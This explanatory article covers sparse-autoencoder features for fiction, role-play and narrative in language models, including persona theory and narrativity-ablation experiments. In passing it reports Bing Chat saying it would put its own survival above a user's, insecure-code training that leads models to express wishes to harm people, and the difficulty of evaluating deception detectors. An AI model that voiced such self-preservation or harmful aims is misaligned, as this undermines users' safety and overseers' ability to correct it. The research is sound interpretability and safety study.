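# Dictionary-learning features for fiction, narrative and role-play in language models

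## How dictionary learning finds features in a language model

Dictionary learning is a family of methods for describing a complicated signal as the sum of a few patterns from a large learned set, called the dictionary. Since 2023 researchers have applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, to study what happens inside them. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some features respond to a topic, such as a bridge or a branch of medicine. Others respond to storytelling, to quoted speech, or to a chatbot playing a part. Features for fiction and role-play are worth studying because a chat model can produce "I am frightened" as a line in a story, as the speech of a pirate whom a user has asked it to play, or as its own answer to a question about itself.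 The words are the same in each case, so researchers have to look for any difference in the surrounding text or inside the model.

A language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. In pre-training, developers train the model on an enormous body of text, including novels and film scripts. The resulting base model continues any text it receives in that text's voice. In post-training, developers train the model on conversations until it replies, by default, as one speaker, the Assistant. Some formats label the speaker of each turn. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, ran experiments on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet with prompts whose turns open with "Human:" or "Assistant:". A post-trained model can still write stories and speak as other people when a user asks.

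### More concepts than neurons

Current language models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers. Each token has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. In Qwen3-8B, one of the models that *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) covers, the list has 4,096 numbers and passes through 36 layers. Halfway through the layers, it holds the sum of what the earlier layers have computed about the token in its context. The list for one token at one layer is an activation vector, which one can picture as an arrow in 4,096-dimensional space.

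A single neuron, one unit in the part of a layer called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), usually doesn't correspond to a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Using this neuron to detect dialogue would also pick up the other three kinds of text.

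The leading explanation is superposition: the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space instead of its own neuron. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks that had to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present on most inputs, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, spread like the corners of a pentagon. Packing concepts this way causes interference, since one active concept looks faintly like its neighbours, and this is tolerable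 only because few concepts are active at once.

The residual stream has no neurons that might be readable on their own. Its individual coordinates are no more likely to be meaningful than any other directions, so researchers have to find the meaningful ones.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

An SAE takes an activation vector x, turns it into a much longer list of mostly zeros, and rebuilds x from that list. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write the two steps as

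$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The first line, the encoder, computes one score per dictionary entry, adds a bias, and passes the result through a function σ that sets most scores to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in activation space, and the decoder adds up these directions, weighted by the nonzero scores. A *feature* is one dictionary entry, consisting of its direction $d_i$ and its activation $f_i(x)$ on a given token. Many papers call this a "latent".

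Three choices of σ are common. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. Top-K keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, keeps scores above it unchanged and sets scores below it to zero. Top-K can set a feature to zero just because other features scored higher. For this reason, He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained with Top-K and then switched to a threshold.

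Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two parts, averaged over a very large number of activations. With ReLU, and directions of length one, it is

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. McDougall and colleagues, who use JumpReLU, instead penalise the *number* of active features, known as L0. Top-K needs no such penalty because K fixes this number. The loss has no term for concepts, and nobody supplies a list of things to find.

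A toy example shows what the penalty does. The activation is four-dimensional, x = (1, 4, 1, 1), and the dictionary has eight directions, each of length one. The encoder's weights equal the directions, its biases are −1 for the first four features and −1.5 for the other four, and the decoder's bias is zero.

| Feature | Direction | Score before bias | After bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
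| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 3.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | (½, −½, ½, −½) | −1.5 | −3 | 0 |
| 8 | (½, −½, −½, ½) | −1.5 | −3 | 0 |

Only features 2 and 5 remain active, and the decoder computes 3 × (0, 1, 0, 0) + 2 × (½, ½, ½, ½) = (1, 4, 1, 1), which equals x exactly. Features 1 to 4 could also rebuild x exactly, with activations 1, 4, 1 and 1, but those activations sum to 7 and the pair's sum to 5, so the pair has the lower loss. If feature 2 meant "inside quotation marks" and feature 5 meant "past-tense narration", the SAE would have turned four numbers that a person can't interpret into two facts about the text.

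Real dictionaries never copy activations this well. Templeton and colleagues report that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the unexplained share for several released dictionaries. It was about 24% for a typical one, a 16,000-feature SAE on layer 12 of the small model Gemma-2-2B. The unexplained variance can include a distinction that the model uses but no feature represents.

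### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

The mathematics of dictionary learning is older than language models, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trace the problem to work on sparse dictionary learning from 1997. The method in its present form began with their paper and one by Bricken and colleagues, published a few weeks apart in the autumn of 2023. Bricken's group trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 8 billion activations from a model with a single layer of 512 neurons, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail.

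In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues showed that dictionary learning could work on a production model. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most of these features did not simply duplicate individual neurons. The features covered many subjects, including people, places, errors in computer code, dialogue and fiction.

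### How researchers read a feature

Training gives each feature a number but no name. To interpret a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the feature is most active. Templeton and colleagues draw their displayed examples from the top 20. Looking only at the strongest passages can make a feature seem more specific than it is. One of their features responds most strongly to references to the Golden Gate Bridge, essentially without exception, but it also responds more weakly to similar bridges and other landmarks. They could measure how often the concept is present when the feature is active, but had much more trouble measuring how often the feature is active when the concept is present.

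Density is the share of samples, or of tokens, on which a feature is active. A feature that fires once per story, on the opening words, has a high density over stories but a very low density over tokens. McDougall and colleagues added a training penalty against dense features, which eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. They also found that rarer features are slightly easier to interpret. The penalty may have a drawback for chat data, where a signal that stays on for every word the Assistant writes would be dense. The penalty makes the SAE less likely to give such a signal a single entry.

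A dictionary can have thousands or millions of features, too many for people to read the passages for each one. Another language model therefore reads passages where the feature fires and writes a short description, called the automatic label. McDougall and colleagues score a label by giving it to a model with a shuffled set of passages and asking the model to pick out the ones on which the feature fires. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that such a label is only correlational, since it describes the text on which a feature fires but not what changes when the feature is removed. Deliberate attempts to break labels have shown that they can also be plainly wrong.

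### How researchers test a feature

Steering means adding a feature's direction to the residual stream, or subtracting it, while the model runs. The Qwen Team give the usual formula:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Here h is the activation, d is the feature's direction, and α is the steering strength. In the toy dictionary, steering with feature 5 at α = 4 turns (1, 4, 1, 1) into (3, 6, 3, 3). Clamping is a variant of steering that holds the feature's activation at a chosen value. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

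Turning up a feature can change a model's style, but turning it up too far can also make the model's answers less accurate. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) turned up a feature for talking like a pirate while asking Meta's Llama model about the Andromeda galaxy. Traces of pirate speech appeared at strength 0.4, and the style shifted fully at about 0.5. Most facts were still right at 0.6, but many were wrong at 1, with sizes and speeds given in nautical units. At 1.4 every factual claim was false, but the language model that graded the answers still gave a high score because it had been told to look for pirate speech.

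Ablation removes a feature's contribution. If feature i has activation $f_i$, the researcher subtracts $f_i d_i$ from the model's activation vector, so ablating feature 5 in the toy case leaves (0, 3, 0, 0). Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against replacing the vector with the SAE's whole reconstruction when ablating a feature, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. That would also remove the reconstruction error, so the measured effect would mix the effect of losing the feature with the effect of losing the error.

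Any intervention changes a model's output somewhat, so a feature's effect needs to be compared with that of random or matched features. Liu and Deng ablated 100 features per layer whose directions point towards a coherent group of words. They paired each with a control feature of matched size, active at the same position, whose direction does not. For each pair, they measured how much each ablation changed the score of the word most closely associated with the word-linked feature. The change was larger for that feature than for the control in 88 to 100% of pairs, with medians of 0.8 to 7.1 against 0.02 to 0.13. Some of this gap is expected because they chose the features for their link to those words, but the small changes from the controls show that ablating an arbitrary feature is not enough to produce the effect.

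An edit can change a model's answer without revealing much about how the model normally produces it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which the edit worked through a pathway that had been dormant until then. Ablation can also make a feature the model does use look unnecessary when another pathway carries the same information.

### Following features through the layers

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its features therefore approximate a step of computation, whereas an SAE's features describe a state. A cross-layer transcoder does this for many layers at once.

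A crosscoder is a single dictionary for several sets of activations. The sets may come from different layers of one model, or from two models being compared, such as a base model and its chat version.

An attribution graph shows which features contributed to which later features and to the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs by replacing the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and tracing the direct effect of each active feature. The graphs also have nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs only partly reveal a model's steps.

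### Why the number of features depends on the dictionary

In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 features. Their 4,096-feature dictionary of the same model had three, one mainly for the letters, one mainly for the digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The number of fiction features found in a model therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary, and counts from different dictionaries are not comparable.

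*DECODE* (2026) describes a related problem called absorption, in which a feature appears to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, where some other feature fires instead. For example, a fiction feature might not fire on detective stories because a detective-story feature fires in its place. A feature's failure to fire is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent the concept.

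A dictionary can lack a feature for a concept the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended strongly on how often it appeared in the training text. By the same reasoning, an SAE trained mostly on web pages would have few examples from which to learn a feature specific to chatbot role-play.

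### The dictionaries in use

Training an SAE on a large model is expensive, and most recent work starts from a released set.

| Dictionary | Language model | Layers | Text for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, five sizes up to 27 billion parameters, base and chat versions | all | pre-training text, then chats for the chat versions |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B, base version | all | SlimPajama (web pages, books, code) |
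| Goodfire SAE | Llama 3.3 70B, chat version | layer 50 only | LMSYS-Chat-1M (chatbot conversations) |
| Qwen-Scope | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, all but one of them base versions | all | in-house pre-training text |

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. It is the broadest of these sets, with up to a million features per SAE as well as transcoders and crosscoders. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the company says its team has made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Llama Scope, by He and colleagues, consists of 256 dictionaries with 32,000 or 128,000 features each.

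The SAE from Goodfire, an interpretability company, has about 121 features active on an average token. Its chat data make it a natural place to look for role-play, but McGrath and colleagues removed about 3.5% of its features before release. Some of these were dead (they never fired), and most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crime, so darker fiction may be under-represented. The SAE's example texts on Neuronpedia, the public website where many researchers look up features, come from 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. That is about a paragraph, which is too short to show a role-play that has run for several turns.

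## What would separate pretended speech from text that reads like fiction

When a model plays a frightened robot, a feature that fires on its reply could be responding to any gloominess in the prose, to the instruction to be someone else, or to the model's writing "I am afraid" without asserting that it is afraid itself. Philosophers of language drew most of the distinctions needed to tell these apart long before chatbots existed.

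### Fiction as pretended assertion

John Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, compares a New York Times report with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which a lieutenant potters about a Dublin garden in 1916. Both writers use words in their ordinary sense, but the reporter is making an assertion. Under Searle's rules, this commits her to the claim's truth and to believing it. She must also be able to give evidence or reasons for it, and it mustn't already be obvious to everyone involved. Murdoch takes on none of these commitments, so she has not made a mistake if the lieutenant never existed.

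Searle says that Murdoch *pretends* to assert. He means pretending as in charades, where someone plays Nixon without trying to fool anyone, rather than pretending to be Nixon to get past the Secret Service. Shared conventions suspend the usual commitments of assertion without changing what the words mean. Searle rejects the rival view that telling a story is a separate speech act, like asserting or asking. He argues that a sentence's meaning determines which act it performs, so if the rival view were right, every sentence would need a second, fictional meaning, and readers would have to relearn the language. Some philosophers still defend the rival view, but they agree with Searle that the novelist isn't asserting anything.

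Searle concludes that a text is fiction because of its author's intention, not any property of its wording, so the same sentence could appear in a novel or a newspaper. A feature that responds only to wording can still be a good guide to fiction, because novelists tend to write differently from reporters. But it will be wrong when a text's style doesn't match its author's intention, as in a novel written like a news report.

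In first-person fiction, the author also pretends to be the narrator. Conan Doyle, for example, pretends to be Dr Watson making assertions about Sherlock Holmes. A stage actor also pretends to be someone else, and Searle likens the script to a recipe for pretending. An instruction such as "you are a ship's computer" resembles the script, and the model's reply resembles the performance. A model writing a third-person story is closer to Murdoch's position.

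Writers who quote a sentence don't commit themselves to its truth, and they don't have to pretend anything. Philosophers distinguish using a sentence from mentioning it. A doctor who writes that a patient said "I am dying" uses the words outside the quotation marks and only mentions the words inside them. She commits herself to reporting the patient accurately, but not to the truth of what the patient said.

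It is unclear whether any of this applies to a language model. Searle holds that nobody can pretend without intending to. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) describes a common view that sincere assertion requires the speaker to believe the claim and intend to communicate it, and questions whether chatbots can have first-person beliefs at all. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) replies that one may call a chatbot's output "quasi-assertion", but that the label doesn't by itself make the output an inhuman form of communication. A study of features can use a weaker notion of commitment, based on how the speaker presents a sentence and whether it later defends the sentence and reasons from it. A liar also presents a sentence as true, so a feature that tracks commitment in this sense should fire on lies as well as honest claims.

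### One sentence in six settings

Three kinds of feature could separate a frightened robot's speech from an ordinary answer:

- A **register detector** responds to wording typical of fiction, whoever is speaking.
- A **frame marker** responds to the presence of a role or story, whatever the wording.
- A **commitment marker** responds to whether the speaker puts a sentence forward as true of itself.

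The sentence "I am afraid of being switched off" can appear in settings that distinguish pretended speech from text that reads like fiction. Because the wording is the same in each setting, any difference in the activations on its words must come from the text before it.

| Cell | Setting | Register detector | Frame marker | Commitment marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The Assistant answers a question about itself, plainly | silent | silent | fires |
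| (b) | The model plays a ship's computer, in plain style | silent | fires | silent |
| (c) | The model plays the same computer, in literary style | fires | fires | silent |
| (d) | The Assistant quotes the line in a factual report on another chatbot | silent | silent | silent |
| (e) | A robot speaks the line in a third-person story | fires | fires | silent |
| (f) | The Assistant answers about itself, sincerely but in literary style | fires | silent | fires |

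Only register changes from (b) to (c) and from (a) to (f), so a register detector should switch on both times and the other two kinds of feature should stay the same. Cell (f) is possible because a speaker can be serious without being plain. Searle's example is the remark that Hegel is a dead horse on the philosophical market, a metaphor that expresses a sincere opinion.

The only difference between (b) and (d) is the frame, since both are in plain style and the speaker doesn't claim the fear as its own in either. (a) differs from (d) only in commitment.

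Comparing an ordinary answer (a) with a story (e) is the most natural experiment but the least informative, because register, frame and commitment all change at once. Comparing (a) with (b) rules out register as the explanation, but frame and commitment still change together. Cells (c) and (e) have identical entries, although the model speaks *as* the machine in (c) and narrates it in (e). A feature that fired in only one of those two would be tracking something the grid leaves out, such as who says "I".

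A feature that fires in (b), (c), (d) and (e) could be a frame marker broad enough to count quotation marks as a frame. It could also be a reversed commitment marker, which fires when the speaker does *not* put the words forward as its own. A dictionary may be more likely to contain the reversed marker than the direct one, because the Assistant stands behind most of what it writes, so a direct marker would fire often and a penalty on dense features would work against it.

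Two further settings would separate these readings. The first is a sentence such as "If I am afraid of being switched off, my answers may show it", where the speaker uses the words "I am afraid of being switched off" without asserting them, outside any role, story or quotation. A reversed commitment marker should fire there and a broad frame marker should not. The second is a sincere remark inside a frame. Searle takes the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, about happy families, to be a genuine assertion that is part of the novel but not part of the fictional story. The chat equivalent would be a model that, while playing the ship's computer, says "I am afraid of being switched off" as an aside about itself. A broad frame marker could stay on through the aside, but a reversed commitment marker should switch off. The dispute over whether suppressing role-play features makes a model's claims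 of experience more honest depends on which kind of marker those features are.

### If the Assistant is a character too

The grid assumes that the speaker in (a) differs in kind from the speaker in (b). *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives reasons to doubt this. A developer can turn a base model into a chatbot by starting the conversation with a hidden script that describes a helpful assistant. The model then continues the assistant's lines as it would any character's. They argue that this is "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice underneath.

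They discuss a statement very close to the one in the grid, in which Microsoft's Bing Chat reportedly told a user in 2023 that it would probably choose its own survival over his. The training text is full of people who say "I" and don't want to die, and of fictional machines that fight to stay on, so a model that continues such text will sometimes produce such lines. This explanation works equally well whether or not a user has asked the model to play a role. If it is right, (a) and (b) differ only in which character is speaking.

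Shanahan and colleagues also doubt that the model settles on a single character. A person playing 20 questions picks an object and sticks to it, but a model that has supposedly picked one can name a different object when the user regenerates its final answer. The new object will also fit everything said so far. They suggest that roles work the same way, with many characters remaining possible and the range narrowing as the conversation goes on. If so, it is hard to say whose commitment a marker would track.

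Their paper is about base models, though, and they say it is unclear how fine-tuning affects the metaphor. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to post-trained models. Pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional figures and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which they describe as something like a character in a story that the model generates. *Fictionalism about Personas* defends the more literal view that personas are fictional characters.

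Some of the support comes from how models generalise. Training a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests can make it express a wish to harm people, but the same training doesn't have that effect if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain this by what the code implies about the character who writes it. They compare a child praised for bullying with a child praised for playing a bully in a school play. They also cite SAE features that respond both to characters in ordinary text and to the Assistant. The insecure-code result is directly relevant to the grid because the code is the same and only the request differs. It shows that framing changes what a model learns about its default speaker, which is compatible with that speaker being one character among many.

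On this account, a feature that fires in (b) but not in (a) might indicate only that someone other than the Assistant is speaking. Even a feature that fires in (a) and (f), the pattern expected of a commitment marker, might indicate only that the Assistant is speaking. An example from Jack Lindsey, quoted in the LessWrong post *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, suggests a test. In a transcript with a speaker labelled John F. Kennedy, the model can answer as Kennedy that he was born in 1917. Within the transcript, that answer is sincere. A feature that fires on Kennedy's answer as well as the Assistant's would be tracking the sincerity of whichever character is speaking. If it fires only for the Assistant, it may be tracking the speaker's identity.

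Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. At one end of their range of views, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other end, the model is an alien creature, a "shoggoth", that wears the Assistant as a mask. If the shoggoth view were right, the Assistant could be sincere in (a) while the model producing it was not.

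### If the default speaker has commitments of its own

David Chalmers, also quoted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, holds that Claude "realizes" the Assistant rather than role-playing it. His claim concerns quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, states attributed to a system because they help to explain its behaviour, so it doesn't require consciousness. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, explain the difference between realizing and role-playing a character through persistence. To realize a character is to have its mental states, whereas an actor who plays Hamlet drops him after the show. If a model always behaved as the Assistant would, calling this role-play wouldn't help anyone predict its behaviour. A pirate persona lasts as long as the user wants a pirate, but the Assistant is there before and after it, which gives researchers a baseline for measuring departures.

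*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* adds that some characters fit a model's circumstances better than others. A simulated Kennedy can't telephone his wife, and he is fluent in every common programming language, which should make him doubt that he is Kennedy. The Assistant expects to interact with users and Python interpreters, which matches what the model encounters. Training in which a model acts and observes the results should therefore favour the Assistant as a self-model.

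Some experimental evidence supports an asymmetry. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B write one-sentence news summaries under 22 personas, then asked it, under each persona and as the plain Assistant, whether it had written them. As the Assistant, the model claimed the librarian's summaries with an average probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with an average probability of 0.05. For distinctive personas such as the pirate and the dragon, the best predictor of a claim was how much less uncertain the model was about the text's next words as that persona than as the Assistant. G. also tried each of the other personas as the reference point in this comparison, and the Assistant ranked among the top three reference points for seven of the eight most distinctive personas. This evidence is correlational, and it concerns who wrote a text, not whether the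 writer meant it.

Marks and colleagues report a result that fits this side better than their own. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished *user* message in which heads would lead to a task the Assistant likes and tails to a harmful one. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, the post-trained model favoured the preferred outcome, while its base model typically stayed near even. So the Assistant's preferences influence text that isn't in the Assistant's voice. They point out that this could also happen without any deeper commitment, if a character's traits spread into everything the model writes.

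The most direct evidence concerns factual beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, and applied it to falsehoods the figure would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. With a system prompt alone, the model answered every question about its identity in character, but its internal representation of truth changed little. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, even fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the scores of these falsehoods by only 0.05. In a model with the kind of broad misalignment that training on insecure code can cause, the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities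 rose by 0.28.

That looks like a default view of the facts that survives a change of character, though it depends partly on the character. For all 15 historical personas, prompting lowered the scores of falsehoods the persona would have rejected more than the scores of falsehoods it would have believed. Berger and Dung also cite work by Lampinen and colleagues (2026) in which a direction for truth changes with the active character. The evidence so far supports a privileged default speaker more clearly than a fixed set of beliefs behind every role.

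### Testing without knowing whether the model is sincere

To check a commitment marker directly, a researcher would need sentences already labelled as sincere or insincere. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the equivalent labels for deception. Researchers often put a model in a fictional scenario to make it deceive, but then it's unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone or writing a deceptive character on request. Prompts can also seem to change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts an earlier one may still be honest. Cell (b) has the same problem, because telling a model that it is a ship's computer might lead it to pretend, or might change what it treats as true of itself.

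Searle tests what an author is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. This test is harder to apply to fear, because nobody has an independent way to check "I am afraid", whereas everyone knows that "the aether transmits light" is a mistake. The answer in (a) also depends on training, since developers can train a model to deny having emotions or to sound eager at all times. If they leave emotional language alone, Marks and colleagues note, the model would probably imitate emotional expressions from its pre-training text. A denial is therefore no more reliable as ground truth than a claim to have emotions. Examining the model's activations doesn't settle the question either, because, as Berger and Dung point out, a pattern of activity representing a belief might belong to the model or to a character it is playing.

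This problem doesn't affect the register and frame columns of the grid, because the experimenter writes the prompts and knows what is in them. The commitment column describes only how the speaker presents the sentence, but it can still be tested in several ways.

A researcher could replace the claims about fear with first-person claims that developers can check, such as "I was trained by Alibaba" or "I can read images", and test them in the same six cells. A feature that tracked commitment to these claims would be a better candidate for tracking commitment to claims about fear, but the researcher would still be assuming that the result carries over.

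Another approach is to measure how the model treats a claim after it appears. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote a persona's false belief into the model's side of the conversation, then objected, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Llama defended the belief 14.2% of the time after fine-tuning on in-character answers, and 62.3% of the time after training on a written description of the character's outlook and on self-descriptions in its voice. The second model also reasoned from the belief more often, in 70.1% of cases compared with 34.5% for the first. A commitment marker should be more active in the second model, even when both produce the same sentence.

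Stepping outside the fiction gives a sharper contrast. Berger and Dung reason that if a model deceives only because it is following an instruction to play along, it should stop once the user clearly asks for honesty. Similarly, a researcher could interrupt the ship's computer, ask the Assistant whether it is itself afraid, and compare the two answers on any words they share. Repeating the question many times helps identify answers the model makes up on the spot, which Shanahan and colleagues expect to vary widely. A stable answer is weaker evidence because a well-defined character would also give one.

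Steering can test whether a feature does what its activations suggest. Amplifying a feature that detects literary register should make an answer more literary without changing how often the model defends it when challenged. Steering a feature that marks commitment to a claim could change how often the model defends that claim while leaving the prose the same.

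## Features that follow how narrative a text is

One way to look for story features is to score many passages for how narrative they are and keep the features whose activity rises with the score. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, did this with GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. All three are base models, so the experiment can't compare the Assistant with a character. It can still show how much of a model's response to fiction is a response to storytelling.

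### Scoring a passage

Narrativity is the degree to which a text has the properties of a story. Liu and colleagues take three such properties from the narrative theorist David Herman, rate each from 1 to 5, and average them:

$$\text{Narrativity} = \frac{\text{Agency} + \text{Event sequencing} + \text{World building}}{3}$$

Agency is high when one or two central figures run through the whole passage, and low when the passage jumps from one figure to the next. Raters score event sequencing by how easily they could put "then" between the sentences. World building depends on whether a reader can imagine being in the scene, so a fairy-tale kingdom can score well with hardly any detail.

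The passages come from NarraDetect, a collection of five-sentence extracts from 18 genres, with a median length of 104 words. Eleven genres are narrative, including fairy tales, novels, memoirs and histories. The other seven include legal contracts, scientific abstracts and book reviews. Three people rated 394 of the passages. Liu and colleagues had three language models rate another 13,530, after checking that the models' overall scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.88 to 0.90. They used the model-rated passages to find features and the human-rated ones to test them, so a feature couldn't pass the test just by fitting quirks of the passages used to find it.

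### Choosing features and removing them

Liu and colleagues averaged each feature's activation over all the tokens in each passage. They then used Spearman's correlation to compare the passages' ranking by this average with their ranking by narrativity. The correlation is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. They kept every feature with a correlation of at least 0.5.

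The researchers next ablated all the kept features together, in every layer, by subtracting their contributions from the residual stream. They measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token in each human-rated passage. If the features matter especially for stories, predictions should worsen more in more narrative passages. The last two columns give the correlation between a passage's narrativity and how much the predictions worsened.

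| Model | Features kept | Share of all features | Kept features removed | Random features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 695 | 0.2% | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,529 | 0.6% | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,211 | 0.1% | 0.84 | 0.04 |

The same procedure gave correlations of 0.65 to 0.84 for MLP neurons, but only −0.01 to 0.27 for attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens.

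The high correlations follow partly from how Liu and colleagues chose the features. Subtracting a feature that is more active on stories changes a story's activations more than a contract's, and bigger changes usually do more damage. The random sets don't rule this out. They contain the same number of features, but only about 60 to 140 of the 16,000 features in a Gemma layer are active on an average token, so most random features contribute nothing there. A stricter control would remove features that contribute as much to the same stories' activations as the chosen ones do, similar to how Liu and Deng paired each feature with a control of matched size.

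### A story about a bicycle

The effect on what the models write is easier to interpret. Liu and colleagues took 90 topics, such as a teacher, an eclipse or a broken promise, and asked for a story and an explanation about each, using five wordings of each request. They left out GPT-2 Small because it couldn't write coherently enough. Two other language models scored the 900 outputs.

Before ablation, Llama's stories averaged 4.05 for agency, 3.27 for event sequencing and 3.28 for world building, compared with 1.78, 1.49 and 1.96 for its explanations. Ablating the kept features lowered Llama's scores by 1.53, 1.20 and 1.03, averaged over both kinds of prompt. Gemma's fell by 1.86, 1.40 and 1.27. Random ablation lowered scores by at most 0.11 in Llama and 0.44 in Gemma.

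Liu and colleagues also sorted the features by the dimension each one tracked best, and removed one group at a time. Here is what Llama wrote when they asked for a story about repairing a bicycle:

| Group removed | Llama's text | Agency | Events | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | A narrator cycling to the store swerves to avoid a car, hits a pothole and falls off | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| agency | Bicycle repair takes patience, and the first step is to identify the problem | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
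| event | A boy called John has a flat tyre and can't ride, but he wants to go to the park | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| world | A narrator gets a flat tyre, and later rides home happy | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Llama answered a request for a story with an explanation when it lacked the agency features. Without the event features, it still wrote about a character, but little happened to him. The word "I" also disappeared without the agency features, probably because Llama lost the central figure. The features are less likely to track first-person speech, since the story about John scored 4 for agency without using "I".

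On average, the effects overlap more than in the example. Removing Llama's agency group cut the agency score of its stories by 2.38, but it also cut event sequencing by 2.02, more than the 1.59 drop from removing the event group. Removing the world group lowered world building by only 0.44 and event sequencing by 0.64. The three groups are therefore not independent controls, and most of the effect comes from the agency features.

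The ablation could have made the stories worse by breaking the model. The share of outputs that were nearly empty or stuck in a loop rose from 2.1% to 12.7% in Gemma and from 8.1% to 14.1% in Llama, about twice the rate under random ablation. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, excluding every prompt that had produced a broken output. The effects changed by at most 0.11 points, so broken outputs don't explain the fall.

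### Full stops among the story features

Neuronpedia had automatic labels for all but one of the 4,435 kept features. "Action" appears in 23% of the labels, "interaction" in 16% and "character" in 11%. Some labels fit very well. One Gemma feature, described as responding to "significant chronological or sequential events", correlates at 0.71 with event sequencing and at most 0.53 with the other dimensions.

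Other labels have nothing to do with stories. A Gemma feature labelled "punctuation and sentence endings" has a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity, above the threshold of 0.5. Similar features reach 0.81 in Llama and 0.72 in GPT-2 Small.

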